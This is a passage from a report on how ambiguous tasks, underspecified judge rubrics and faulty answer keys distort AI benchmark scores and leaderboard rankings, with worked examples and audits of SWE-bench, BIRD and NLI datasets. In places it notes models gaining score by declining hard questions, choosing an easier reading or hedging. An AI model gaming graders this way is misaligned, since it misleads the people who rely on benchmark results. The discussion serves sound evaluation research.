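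### Models that recognize ambiguity but rarely ask

Models seldom ask clarifying questions unless something in the prompt encourages it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA. When the prompt asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones. When the prompt contained only the question, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for about 5 percent of the ambiguous ones. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made the models ask even less.

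The gap is real but smaller than these figures suggest, because most of the models also labeled many clear questions as ambiguous. A model that calls almost everything ambiguous will identify most ambiguous questions without understanding them. The models were old, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5. But Baan and colleagues found the same habit in somewhat newer models, which asked for clarification or declined to answer on only 3 percent of questions.

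Su and Cardie blame training that rewards helpful-looking answers. Benchmarks add to the problem if they score a clarifying question the same as a wrong answer, since a model then always does at least as well by guessing.

Baan and colleagues showed each model ten of its own answers to a question and let it choose whether to answer, ask or decline. The accuracy of Qwen3-14B rose from 40.1 to as much as 63.8 percent. Most of that gain came from declining, because the researchers calculated accuracy only on the questions a model did not decline. A benchmark that uses this rule should also report how many questions each model declined, because a model could raise its score by skipping the hard ones.

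Some of the clarifying questions were about ambiguities that didn't exist. When a model's ten answers named different actors for the same role, it sometimes asked which version of the film the user meant, although there was only one. The answers differed because the model was unsure of the facts, but it treated the question as unclear. Such clarifying questions earn no credit if the simulated user can reply "I don't know", as it could in this study.

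### Coding agents with a user to consult

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to SWE-bench Verified. They had GPT-4o shorten each of the 500 GitHub issues into a vague summary, then compared agents given the full issue, agents given only the summary, and agents given the summary and required to consult a simulated user. The simulated user could read the full issue and told the agent if the issue didn't contain the requested detail.

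All three conditions used the original tests to grade solutions. This is still a single key, but it is fairer when the agent can find out which reading it follows. A simulated user also requires no additional tests, so it takes less work than many other remedies for coding tasks.

Models solved up to 74 percent more tasks when they consulted the user than when they had only the summary. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of the performance it had with the full issue, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54 percent. Part of the improvement may have come from help unrelated to vagueness, since the user also knew which files needed changes. Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked which files to change in 9 percent of tasks and solved 60 percent of those, compared with 38 percent of the others.

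In a separate experiment, the agents received either the full issue or the summary and could decide whether to ask questions. The researchers counted two kinds of mistake: asking about a full issue and failing to ask about a summary. Claude Sonnet 4 did best. With a prompt that strongly encouraged questions, it asked about 3 percent of the full issues and failed to ask about 18 percent of the summaries. With a neutral prompt, it failed to ask about 44 percent of the summaries. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any prompt, and with moderate encouragement Llama asked about 95 percent of the full issues. Counting both mistakes addresses one of the shortcomings of Ask-F1, because including clear tasks makes it possible to identify agents that ask too much.

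Newer agents also did poorly when they had to discover the gaps while working. On the coding tasks in HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 69.1 percent within three attempts when Trinh and colleagues supplied all the missing information, but only 9.4 percent when it had to ask. GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 67.3 to 1.3 percent. The benchmark's design partly explains these drops, because the researchers chose gaps that an agent could not fill by guessing, and an agent must resolve all of them to pass.

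### Separate tests for each reading

If nobody is available to answer questions, a coding benchmark can accept several readings by having a set of tests for each. In the earlier date example, one set would require `parse_date('3/4/2021')` to return April 3 and the other would require March 4. Both would include the existing tests for features that already worked.

Any-reading credit then means that a patch must pass all the tests in at least one set. Accepting either answer test by test would be too lenient. Suppose the day-first set also requires June 5 for "5/6/2021", and the month-first set requires May 6. A patch that returns April 3 for the first date and May 6 for the second gives an accepted answer each time, but it follows no consistent rule, so it would be useless in practice.

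Likelihood-weighted credit is just as easy to apply here if the benchmark's builders can estimate how many users would want each format. Coverage, precision and set F1 are harder to apply because a patch normally makes the program behave in only one way. A model would have to submit a separate patch for each reading, and the grader would have to run every patch against every set of tests.

Crediting more than one reading is practical for database queries, which are short and quick to run. Saparina and Lapata compare each query's results with those of the reference queries, although a wrong query can occasionally return the right rows by coincidence. Crediting several readings is much less practical for a large software project, where a task with several open points could need many sets of tests.

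A model could also include a note with its reading, and the grader could use the note to choose which tests to run. This would prevent a patch from passing by accident under a different reading.

Writing a separate test for each reading works only when a task has a few distinct readings. It doesn't work for the scikit-learn task that requires an exact warning message, because a programmer could reasonably word that warning in many ways. In such cases, a looser test that checks only whether a warning appears is better.

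## When the judge could reasonably give more than one rating

The rubric a judge uses to mark responses can be as underspecified as any task, and there are no unit tests to loosen.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what a senator shouted at a protester, and the chatbot correctly replies, "He called her a pathetic worm." A judge must answer yes or no to "Is this reply toxic?" The rubric defines a toxic reply as one that is insulting but has no rule about quotations. The judge could reasonably answer yes because the reply contains an insult, or no because the chatbot only reported it.

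Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this *rating indeterminacy* in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It occurs when the rating criteria have several valid interpretations, so more than one rating of the same response is reasonable. This can happen even when the chatbot's task is clear, as it is here.

A related workshop paper, *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, describes two causes. An instruction can be *ambiguous* because it gives too little context to infer what a speaker meant, or *vague* because it relies on a poorly defined concept. The quoted insult is a problem of vagueness, since the rubric doesn't define "toxic" precisely enough. Irony is often a problem of missing context. A judge who sees only "Great work, genius" can't tell whether it's praise or an insult. Showing the judge more of the conversation would probably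 settle that, but the rubric needs a rule for how to rate quoted insults.

### Other reasons why ratings differ

Raters also disagree because some of them make mistakes. A rater who overlooks the word "worm" and answers "no" would probably correct the answer on a second look.

Differences in values are harder to remove. Suppose a reply calls the senator a clown. One rater thinks mocking politicians is harmless, and another thinks it degrades public debate. Both understand the rubric the same way, and each sees only one correct rating. A stricter rubric could tell them which standard to apply, but it wouldn't change what they believe.

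Judge models also give different ratings when they rate the same response more than once. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 models rate the same responses ten times each. The most consistent models gave their most frequent rating less than 80 percent of the time, and the least consistent about 40 percent. Part of this variation may occur because a model might alternate between 7 and 8 if it judges both equally reasonable. But we can't tell from the ratings alone whether a model is alternating between reasonable options or varying erratically.

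### Forced choice and response sets

Before relying on a judge model, developers usually compare its ratings with people's. They collect several human ratings for each response in a sample, treat the most common rating as correct, and count how often the model agrees. The raters normally have to pick exactly one option, which is called *forced choice*. Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking instead for a *response set*, meaning every rating the rater considers reasonable.

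A yes-or-no question has three possible response sets: only "yes", only "no", or both. Forced choice allows only two answers, so raters who find both reasonable have to break the tie somehow, and the record doesn't show that there was a tie.

Suppose 100 people rate the reply about the senator. Of these, 20 find only "yes" reasonable, 20 find only "no" reasonable, and 60 find both reasonable. If three quarters of the 60 choose "yes" when they have to pick one, then 20 + 0.75 × 60 = 65 people answer "yes", and the official label is "toxic".

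Now suppose that developers run each of two judge models 100 times on the same reply:

| | Only "yes" reasonable | Both reasonable | Only "no" reasonable | Forced choice "yes" | Forced choice "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 60 | 20 | 65 | 35 |
| Judge A | 20 | 60 | 20 | 35 | 65 |
| Judge B | 65 | 0 | 35 | 65 | 35 |

Judge A has the same response sets as the people, but when it finds both ratings reasonable, it chooses "no" three quarters of the time, so its majority label is the opposite of theirs. Judge B, unlike the people, never finds both ratings reasonable, but its forced choices match theirs perfectly.

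The ranking of the two judges depends on how developers measure agreement:

| Measure | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Same majority label as the people | No | Yes |
| KL divergence between forced choices (0 is best) | 0.19 | 0 |
| Squared error between response sets (0 is best) | 0 | 0.225 |

KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it is the sum over both options of h × ln(h / j), where h is the share of people who chose the option and j is the share of the judge's runs that chose it. The squared error instead compares how often each option appears in the people's and the judge's response sets. "Yes" and "no" each appear in 80 percent of the people's sets, but "yes" appears in 65 percent of Judge B's sets and "no" in 35 percent, so the error is 0.15² + 0.45² = 0.225.

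The difference can affect decisions. Suppose a company blocks any reply if at least 70 percent of people would accept "toxic" as a rating for it. Based on the people's response sets, this reply should be blocked. Judge A would block it, but Judge B would let it through. Developers who compared only forced choices would have picked Judge B.

Collecting more forced choices would not reveal the mistake. Even if developers knew that people break three quarters of their ties toward "yes", they could get a total of 65 "yes" ratings whether none, 60, or as many as 87 people found both ratings reasonable.

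### Adding a "maybe" option

One solution is to add a third option, "maybe", which raters must choose whenever they find both "yes" and "no" reasonable. The people and Judge A would then each give 20 "yes", 60 "maybe" and 20 "no", while Judge B would still give 65 "yes" and 35 "no". Guerdan and colleagues call such a rating task *fully specified* because it has one option for each possible response set. They prove that, if raters make no errors, forced choices reveal the response sets only when the task is fully specified.

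Raters need the rule because, without it, one might use "maybe" for a mildly insulting reply, another might use it when unsure of the facts, and a third might find both ratings reasonable but still choose "yes". When raters choose the better of two responses, a clearly defined "tie" option serves the same purpose.

A single extra option isn't enough for longer scales. A five-point scale has 31 possible response sets if raters can combine the points freely, so it is more practical to let them tick every reasonable rating.

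A "maybe" option lets the judge record the ambiguity but doesn't resolve it. If the benchmark's builders know whether quoted insults should count, they should say so in the rubric, just as they would add a missing requirement to a coding task. "Maybe" is more useful when they have no good reason to prefer one reading, or can't foresee every case that needs a rule.

### What happens when developers choose a judge

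Guerdan and colleagues tested how much the choice of measure matters on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial language models. The tasks came from existing datasets in which at least three people had rated each item for a property such as toxicity, fluency or factual consistency. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), describes the experiment with eight models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B.

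The experiment worked as follows:

1. The researchers ran each model ten times per item to estimate its forced choices and its response sets.
2. The datasets contained only forced choices from people, so the researchers simulated the human response sets. They assumed a probability, β, that a rater who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. In the example about the senator, 35 people chose "no" and 15 of them also found "yes" reasonable, so β is 15/35, or 0.43.
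3. They ranked the models by various agreement measures and took the top model from each ranking.
4. They compared that model with the best available one on two practical jobs. One was *content filtering*, or deciding which responses to block. The other was *prevalence estimation*, or estimating what share of a system's responses have some property.

Some measures, including Cohen's kappa and the hit rate (the share of items where the labels match), compared only the majority labels. Others, such as KL divergence, compared the full distributions of forced choices. The researchers preferred the squared error between response sets.

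The judge models broke ties very differently. When they rated the fluency of summaries, for example, β ranged from 0.10 to 0.53. Measures based on majority labels led to poor choices of judge even when the simulated human β was small. KL divergence did best among the forced-choice measures and nearly matched the squared error until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. It did so only with the human distribution first, as in the formula above, because swapping the two distributions changes the result.

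In the worst case, a judge picked by the standard approach performed 31 percent worse than the one picked using response sets. The loss in performance varied by task. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, Cohen's kappa picked the same judge as the practical test did. On the fluency task, KL divergence with the judge's distribution as the first argument picked GPT-3.5 Turbo, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most accurate estimates of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error.

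These results are good evidence that tie-breaking can mislead developers, but weaker evidence of how often it does. No person in the experiment gave a response set, so the true value of β for people is unknown. The researchers also used the simulated response sets to define success at both practical jobs, which gave an advantage to a measure based on response sets.

Guerdan and colleagues also propose a cheaper method for developers who already have forced choices. The developers collect both forced choices and response sets for a small sample, learn how raters choose when several ratings seem reasonable, and use this to estimate the missing response sets. With 100 paired ratings, the judges selected this way were almost as good as those selected with complete response sets.

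That test was probably too easy, because the simulation used the same β for every item in a task and real items differ. Suppose developers estimate a β of 0.43 from borderline replies and apply it to a harmless weather forecast that 98 of 100 raters call "not toxic". They would conclude that 2 + 0.43 × 98, or about 44, of the raters find "toxic" reasonable. A real sample should include both clear and borderline items, and developers should estimate tie-breaking separately for each kind.

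### Scoring against all the labels

An older proposal keeps forced choice but drops the single correct label. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 items to build a dataset called ChaosNLI. Most of the items ask whether a statement is definitely correct given some context (*entailment*), definitely incorrect (*contradiction*) or neither (*neutral*).

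In one item, a person is gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute attached, and the statement is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute". Fifty people chose entailment and 50 chose neutral. The official label was entailment, so a model that answered "neutral" would be marked wrong even though half of the people chose the same answer.

For the SNLI and MNLI parts of the dataset, Nie and colleagues picked items on which only three of the five original labels agreed. After each item received 100 new labels, the majority label changed for 25 percent of the SNLI items and 32 percent of the MNLI items. The changed items make up only about 4 percent of the full SNLI development set and 5 percent of the full MNLI development set.

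The models of the time were almost perfect on items where people agreed and barely better than random guessing where people disagreed most. Nie and colleagues therefore proposed scoring models by how closely their predicted probabilities match the distribution of human labels. On the parachute item, the best prediction would be 50 percent entailment and 50 percent neutral.

Estimating the distribution of ratings reliably takes many raters. If people are evenly split between two options, the share choosing one of them has a standard error of about 22 percentage points in a sample of five, compared with 5 points in a sample of 100. Many datasets have only three to five ratings per item, which give a rough idea of the true split.

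Researchers have continued this work in a series of competitions on learning with disagreements. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third, which covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and inference. Fifteen teams submitted predictions. One task was to predict the distribution of labels for each item, and the other was to predict what each rater would choose.

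The organizers replaced cross-entropy because research had found that it behaves counterintuitively. For unordered labels, they used versions of the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. If people split 65 to 35 and a model predicts 35 to 65, the distance is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

For numerical scales they used the Wasserstein distance, which, unlike the Manhattan distance, counts how far apart the ratings are. Suppose everyone gives a response 5 out of 6. A model that predicts 4 has a Wasserstein distance of 1, and a model that predicts 1 has a distance of 4. The Manhattan distance is 2 for both, although the first prediction is closer.

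Predicting the distribution was difficult. On irony, the best system had an average distance of 0.42, compared with 0.52 for always predicting the most common distribution in the training data. The three best systems overall first predicted each rater's label and then combined the predictions. The winning team found that examples of a rater's earlier choices helped a lot, while age, gender and other demographic details made almost no difference. Every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show whether these systems could predict the labels of new raters.

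Scoring against a distribution is fairer than scoring against a majority label, but it still can't distinguish Judge A from a bad judge. ChaosNLI instructed uncertain raters to "just choose the best category", so the even split on the parachute item could come from 100 people who found both labels reasonable, or from 50 who were sure of one label and 50 who were sure of the other. A judge that accepts both labels would agree with all 100 raters in the first case, but in the second it would accept a label that each rater had ruled out.

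### Ambiguity or carelessness?

Critics can also object that some of the disagreement is just carelessness. If 10 percent of raters click at random, a model scored against the full distribution has to predict their mistakes. Collecting more labels measures those mistakes more precisely but doesn't remove them.

Nie and colleagues tried to keep careless raters out. Workers had to label five easy items correctly before they could start, and about 40 percent of those who tried the SNLI and MNLI test failed. One in ten of the later items was a hidden check with a known answer, and workers whose accuracy on these fell below 75 percent lost access.

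Accuracy on the easy items eventually leveled off at about 92 percent, so roughly 8 percent of answers may disagree even on a clear question. In another item, a woman on a bench is wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Ninety-three people chose neutral and seven chose entailment. Ordinary mistakes could account for all seven, but not for the even split on the parachute item.

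Response sets deal with the objection more directly, because raters who see two reasonable answers can report both. If most raters of the parachute item ticked both entailment and neutral, carelessness would be an unlikely explanation. But raters can tick the wrong boxes. Guerdan and colleagues allow for this in a fuller version of their model, which distinguishes the set a rater reports from the set that rater would consistently choose with care. Their main experiments assume the two sets are identical.

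To tell a mistaken label from a second reasonable answer, researchers need to ask raters again or ask for their reasons. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did both in *VariErr NLI*. Four annotators labeled 500 inference items and explained each label, producing 1,933 explanations. Each annotator then judged whether each label-explanation pair was valid. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which reanalyzes the data, reports that this second round took place two months later and that the annotators didn't know who had written which explanation. A label is probably a mistake if the person who gave it later rejects their own reason for it. An item probably has two reasonable answers if several people accept the reasons for two different labels.

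The 2025 competition used only the first-round labels from this dataset, so the target distributions it scored against still included mistakes that the second round could have identified.

The same dataset suggests that response sets may miss some indeterminacy. Annotators could give an item more than one label, but they wrote slightly fewer than the 2,000 explanations that one label per person per item would produce. Most probably stopped after the first label that seemed right, especially since each extra label required another explanation. AmbigQA's workers also often missed answers that others had found. Raters may therefore need to consider each option separately, for example by answering "Could a careful person call this reply toxic?" and then "Could a careful person call it not toxic?"

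## What ambiguous items and their remedies do to scores and rankings

If all models miss the keyed reading of ambiguous items equally often, their scores drop by similar amounts and the ranking mostly stays the same. But a worse model can rank above a better one if it picks the keyed reading more often.

### Two equally able models

Suppose 20 percent of a benchmark's items have two equally reasonable readings, and the key accepts only one. Models A and B each solve 90 percent of the clear items, and each is also right 90 percent of the time on the ambiguous items under whichever reading it adopts. But A adopts the keyed reading 80 percent of the time, and B only 50 percent.

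| | Points from clear items | Points from ambiguous items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, 90% ability | 80 × 0.90 = 72.0 | 20 × 0.8 × 0.90 = 14.4 | 86.4% |
| Model B, 90% ability | 80 × 0.90 = 72.0 | 20 × 0.5 × 0.90 = 9.0 | 81.0% |
| Model B, 92% ability | 80 × 0.92 = 73.6 | 20 × 0.5 × 0.92 = 9.2 | 82.8% |

With 92 percent ability, B is the better model and still ranks 3.6 points lower. It would need 96 percent to draw level.

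The calculation assumes that the ambiguous items are no harder than the clear ones and that an answer to the other reading never passes. It also assumes that A's tendency to choose the keyed reading isn't a skill. A's training data might have included the answers, or A might interpret items the way the people who wrote the key do. If most users meant the keyed reading, some of A's extra points would reflect skill.

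The losses would cancel if both models adopted the keyed reading half the time. A model with 90 percent ability would then average 81.0 percent and one with 92 percent would average 82.8, so their order would be right and the gap only slightly smaller. Ambiguity would still add chance variation, raising the standard deviation of the 90 percent model's score on 500 items from about 1.3 to 1.6 points. A longer benchmark would reduce both standard deviations, but not the 5.4-point gap between A and B in the table.

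The effects of a model's fixed habits can also cancel out, depending on the answer keys. A model that always reads dates the American way gets about half of the ambiguous date items wrong if the keys are evenly split between the two conventions, but nearly all of them wrong if every key comes from a European project.

Some real benchmarks resemble the case where losses cancel. *JAMMEval* (2026) cleaned up a collection of Japanese benchmarks about images, partly by replacing ambiguous questions with ones that have an objective answer. Accuracy rose and results generally varied less from run to run, but the ranking of models hardly changed on most of the benchmarks.

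### Removing flagged tasks from coding leaderboards

Wang and colleagues recalculated public leaderboards without the tasks that their AI auditor had flagged in trajectory mode. Removing every task with a major or minor fault raised average scores by 9.9 points on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.

The size of the increase depends heavily on the rule for removing tasks. The leading model on SWE-bench Verified originally scored 79.2 percent. Its score rose to 84.1 percent after removing tasks with major faults, and to 90.8 percent after also removing those with minor faults. Judging by the published percentages, the broader rule removed roughly 100 of the 500 tasks, about a third of which the model had passed.

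The top three systems on SWE-bench Verified kept their places under both rules. Under the broader rule, one system rose from 15th to 7th and another fell from 5th to 13th. These moves mean little, because the systems in 4th to 15th place ended up within 0.8 points of each other, or about three tasks.

Terminal-Bench 2 had a more meaningful change. Two of its entries run the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, inside different agent software:

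| Agent software | Original score | Without major faults | Without major or minor faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForgeCode | 81.8% (2nd) | 84.9% (2nd) | 88.2% (5th) |
| Terminus-KIRA | 74.7% (11th) | 83.2% (9th) | 88.4% (4th) |

ForgeCode's 7.1-point lead came entirely from flagged tasks, and mostly from tasks with major faults, which expertise supposedly can't overcome. ForgeCode's entries with two other models also dropped in the ranking. ForgeCode may fill gaps in the prompts in ways that the tests happen to accept, which would make it a real example of Model A. It might also be better at finding missing information, in which case the auditor was wrong to call some of those faults major.

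Removing items changes rankings even when the items are sound, so a study needs a comparison with random removal. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) includes one for TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. The researchers removed 314 of 790 answer pairs to stop models from picking the true answer by surface features of the wording. They compared the rankings of 14 models before and after with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.915, compared with an average of 0.961 for 50 random subsets of the same size, and 8 percent of those subsets fell below 0.915. Much of the change in rankings could therefore have come from having fewer items. The changes on the coding leaderboards need the same comparison before anyone attributes them to faulty tasks.

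### Are flagged tasks just the ones that agents fail?

In trajectory mode, the auditor can see which attempts failed. If it flagged tasks just because attempts at them failed, removing those tasks would raise scores even on a benchmark with no flaws.

Wang and colleagues checked whether the auditor was reporting faults merely because the agent had failed. They sorted tasks by whether the auditor had reported a major fault and whether the agent had passed. Trajectory mode, which reads the agent's attempts, reports more major faults than static mode, which does not. If failure alone explained the extra reports, they would all be on failed tasks. But on most of the benchmarks, trajectory mode flagged about as many passed tasks as static mode did, or more.

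This rules out only the extreme version of the objection. Suppose an agent passes 70 of 100 sound tasks, and the auditor wrongly flags 7 of the passes and 12 of the failures. Removing all 19 raises the score from 70 percent to 78 percent (63 of 81), even though many of the flagged tasks were passes.

The increase in scores can't show whether the flagged faults are real either, because agents would also fail more often on flagged tasks if the auditor was biased. Human review is better evidence. Reviewers fully agreed with 92 percent of a sample of major findings from SWE-bench Verified, but with only 63 percent of a sample of minor findings from static audits of 12 benchmarks. The leader's rise from 79.2 to 84.1 percent is therefore much better supported than its further rise to 90.8. A competent developer can also overcome a minor fault with some work, so removing tasks with minor faults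 makes the benchmark easier as well as cleaner.

### Correcting a database benchmark

Correcting items produces different results from removing them. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied two benchmarks in which a system turns a question into a database query. BIRD has a popular leaderboard with about 100 entries, and Spider 2.0-Snow has especially long and complex queries.

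The audit had three steps:

1. An AI assistant ran trial queries on the database to check each question and its reference query, then wrote a report.
2. Two SQL experts independently reviewed every item the assistant had flagged, and all four of the paper's authors discussed any disagreement.
3. The experts looked for the same faults in other items that used the same database. For BIRD, they also added faults from an earlier audit.

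They found faults in 263 of 498 items in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD, or 52.8 percent. On Spider 2.0-Snow, they found faults in 76 of the 121 items with public reference queries, or 62.8 percent. Some items had several faults:

| Fault | Example | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't match the question | The question excludes the limits of a range, but the query includes them | 77 | 37 |
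| The query misuses the data | The question concerns a post's owner, but the query looks up people who edited it | 152 | 44 |
| Wrong knowledge of the subject | The annotators took "K-12" to mean grades 1 to 12, without kindergarten | 28 | 9 |
| Ambiguous question | "Doctor's diagnosis" could refer to a column in either of two tables | 78 | 18 |

Ambiguous questions therefore make up about 16 percent of all items in BIRD Mini-Dev and 15 percent in Spider 2.0-Snow, close to the 20 percent in the example with Models A and B. The category also includes unclear output formats, some of which are closer to hidden requirements than to second readings. On seven Spider questions, for instance, a query fails unless it strips out quotation marks, a requirement that appears nowhere in the questions.

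To measure the effect on scores, Jin and colleagues drew 100 random items from BIRD's development set and corrected 48 of them. They changed the reference query in 41 items and the question's wording in 19. One question asked which driver had the slowest time on the third lap of the French Grand Prix. It didn't specify the year or whether to give the driver's name or ID number. The reference query also sorted the times as text, which makes 9:58 look slower than 11:00. The corrected question covers every year and asks for the ID, and the corrected query converts the times to numbers.

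The researchers then ran 16 open-source systems from the leaderboard on both versions. Twelve scores rose and four fell. The ranking changed a great deal:

| System | Original rank | Rank after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

GSR dropped nine places although its score rose slightly, because most of the other systems gained far more.

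CHESS gained the most, rising from 62 to 81 percent. For 12 of the items it newly passed, the researchers had corrected only the reference query. In 11 of those, the query CHESS wrote for the original item already matched the correction and had been wrongly marked as a failure. In five of the 12, the annotators had forgotten DISTINCT, a keyword that keeps a query from counting the same thing twice.

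SFT CodeS-15B, a fine-tuned model, fell from 56 to 52 percent. It lost ten passes on items where both the question and the query had changed, and two more because it had left out DISTINCT, as the annotators had. A model fine-tuned on a benchmark's training examples could easily learn the annotators' habits, including their mistakes, and would then have the same advantage as Model A. Two items are too few to show that this happened here.

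The sample's original ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so the 100 items were reasonably representative. The correlation between the sample's original and corrected rankings was only 0.32, which is not clearly different from zero with 16 systems. Another sample of 100 would probably produce a somewhat different order, because each item is worth one point and many systems have close scores.

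Most of the faults were wrong keys, so it's harder to tell how much of the change came from ambiguity, though a further test gives some indication. When people corrected only the keys (the reference queries) and left the questions and background notes alone, the resulting ranking correlated at 0.59 with the fully corrected one. Also fixing the questions and notes, which the systems read, therefore changed the ranking substantially. But that text contained false background information as well as ambiguous wording, and the test doesn't separate their effects.

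On average, the corrections turned 16.4 of a system's failures into passes and 8.0 of its passes into failures. An audit of failures alone would have missed most of the passes that became failures.

### Audits that start from failures

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified started from tasks that its o3 model often failed, and OpenAI's filter for SWE-Bench Pro also drew on failed attempts. Starting from failures biases any score calculated afterward.

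Suppose a model passes 70 of 100 tasks. Auditors read its 30 failures and remove 12 faulty tasks, which raises the score to 70 out of 88, or 80 percent. This audit could not have lowered the score, because the auditors didn't examine the passes. If 10 of the 70 passes were incomplete solutions that low-coverage tests failed to catch, a full audit would lower the score to 60 out of 88, or 68 percent.

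The method can also favor the model whose failures the auditors review. If o3 happened to choose the reading of an ambiguous task that matches the answer key, it passed, and the auditors never reviewed the task. A rival model that chose the other reading still loses the point. Auditors can reduce this advantage by reviewing failures from several unrelated models.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how much a sample of failures can mislead, using 50,000 labeled photographs from ImageNet that people have since relabeled. Overall, 11.1 percent of the original labels were wrong, but the rate was 61 percent among the 1,892 images where all 66 of the study's main classifiers disagreed with the original label. An auditor who checked only those images and applied their error rate to all 50,000 would overstate the problem more than fivefold. The auditor would also find only about a fifth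 of the wrong labels, because at least one classifier agreed with each of the remaining wrong labels.

A high fault rate also doesn't necessarily mean that scores will change much. ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark of images that an earlier model couldn't classify. Guo reports that 32 percent of its images from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. When Guo scored models against the objects that people found in these images, the best model's accuracy changed by 1.0 point, and models in the top ten moved by at most two places.

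Other researchers have audited passes by running more tests on patches that SWE-bench had accepted:

- In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), researchers ran all of each project's tests, not just those in the files that the original fix had changed. On average, 7.8 percent of the accepted patches were wrong, which lowered scores by 4.5 points.
- *UTBoost* (2025) describes a tool that adds tests, which the researchers combined with a better program for reading test results. They found 169 wrongly accepted patches on SWE-bench Verified. The leader fell from 55 to 53.6 percent and tied with the runner-up.
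- The team behind *SWE-ABS* (2026) wrote more demanding tests, which rejected 2,184 of 11,041 accepted patches, or about 20 percent. The leading agent, TRAE, dropped from first place to fifth.

Stricter tests can bring back the original problem by demanding a detail that the task leaves open. *SWE-ABS* found that its new tests were overfitted in 53 tasks and had to fix them.

TRAE's result shows that an audit's effect depends heavily on the kind of audit. TRAE originally scored 78.8 percent. When Wang and colleagues removed flagged tasks, what appears to be the same submission rose to 90.3 percent and kept its rank.

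People who maintain the software are stricter still. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports on a METR study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests. They also approved only 68 percent of the original human fixes, so METR adjusted for their strictness, and the adjusted approval rate was still about 24 percentage points below the SWE-bench score. The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style even though they fixed the bug, so that gap isn't simply the share of false positives.

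### Four remedies on one benchmark

Even after a complete audit, the benchmark's builders must decide what to do with the ambiguous items. Suppose they have 100 coding tasks, of which 80 are short and clear, while the other 20 are longer and each have two reasonable readings, only one of which the tests accept.

Model C solves 72 of the clear tasks and could solve 10 of the ambiguous ones if the intended reading were stated. Model D solves 68 of the clear tasks and could solve 16 ambiguous ones. D is slightly better overall, with 84 tasks to C's 82. But C's answers follow the intended reading more often, so each model passes 8 of the ambiguous tasks and C scores higher, 80 to 76.

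| What the builders do | Model C | Model D | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 76% | C |
| Remove the 20 ambiguous tasks | 90% | 85% | C |
| Rewrite them, adding only the missing requirement | 82% | 84% | D |
| Rewrite them, but give away part of the solution | 88% | 85% | C |
| Any-reading credit, if both readings are equally hard | 82% | 84% | D |
| Any-reading credit, if one reading is easier and C always picks it | 87% | 84% | C |
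| Publish scores with and without the 20 tasks | 80% and 90% | 76% and 85% | C on both |

Removing the ambiguous items eliminates the unfair losses here but still leaves the models in the wrong order, because it also removes the long tasks that D is good at. The 2024 filter for SWE-bench Verified likewise removed most of the longer tasks. A benchmark filtered this way measures performance on small, tidy tasks, so a company that wants help with large, messy ones may choose the wrong model.

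Rewriting keeps the long tasks, but the new instructions should not explain how to solve them. In the fourth row, they also explain how to organize the code, which helps C with six more tasks and D with only one, since D could already work out most of the design. Some tasks in SWE-Bench Pro had this fault. The rewritten Grand Prix question is a better example because it specifies exactly what to return without explaining how to find it.

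Any-reading credit keeps the item's original wording, but some readings may be easier than others. In the scikit-learn task, retiring the `copy` setting is probably easier than making it work. If both solutions pass, a model can earn the point by always choosing the easier one. The lenient form can also reward a model for hedging.

A more lenient grader can replace one kind of error with another. Zeng, Parthasarathi and Hakkani-Tur (2022), in *N-Best Hypotheses Reranking for Text-to-SQL Systems*, examined predictions for Spider, an older benchmark with one reference query per question. Comparing the queries themselves wrongly rejected about 4.8 percent of the predictions, because the same request can be written as different queries. Comparing the queries' results instead reduced wrong rejections to 0.8 percent but wrongly accepted 4.4 percent.

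Publishing two scores doesn't correct the ranking of C and D, but it lets a reader calculate that each model passed 8 of the 20 disputed tasks, so C's whole lead comes from the clear ones. A reader who also knows that the disputed tasks are the long ones can see why that lead might not matter.

### A second score and an audit trail

Ganhotra proposed in November 2026 that no leaderboard should appear "without an audit trail", a record that accompanies each score. It would report:

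- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed;
- which unstated requirements the tests enforce;
- what the builders did to keep the answers out of training data;
- how much uncertainty remains;
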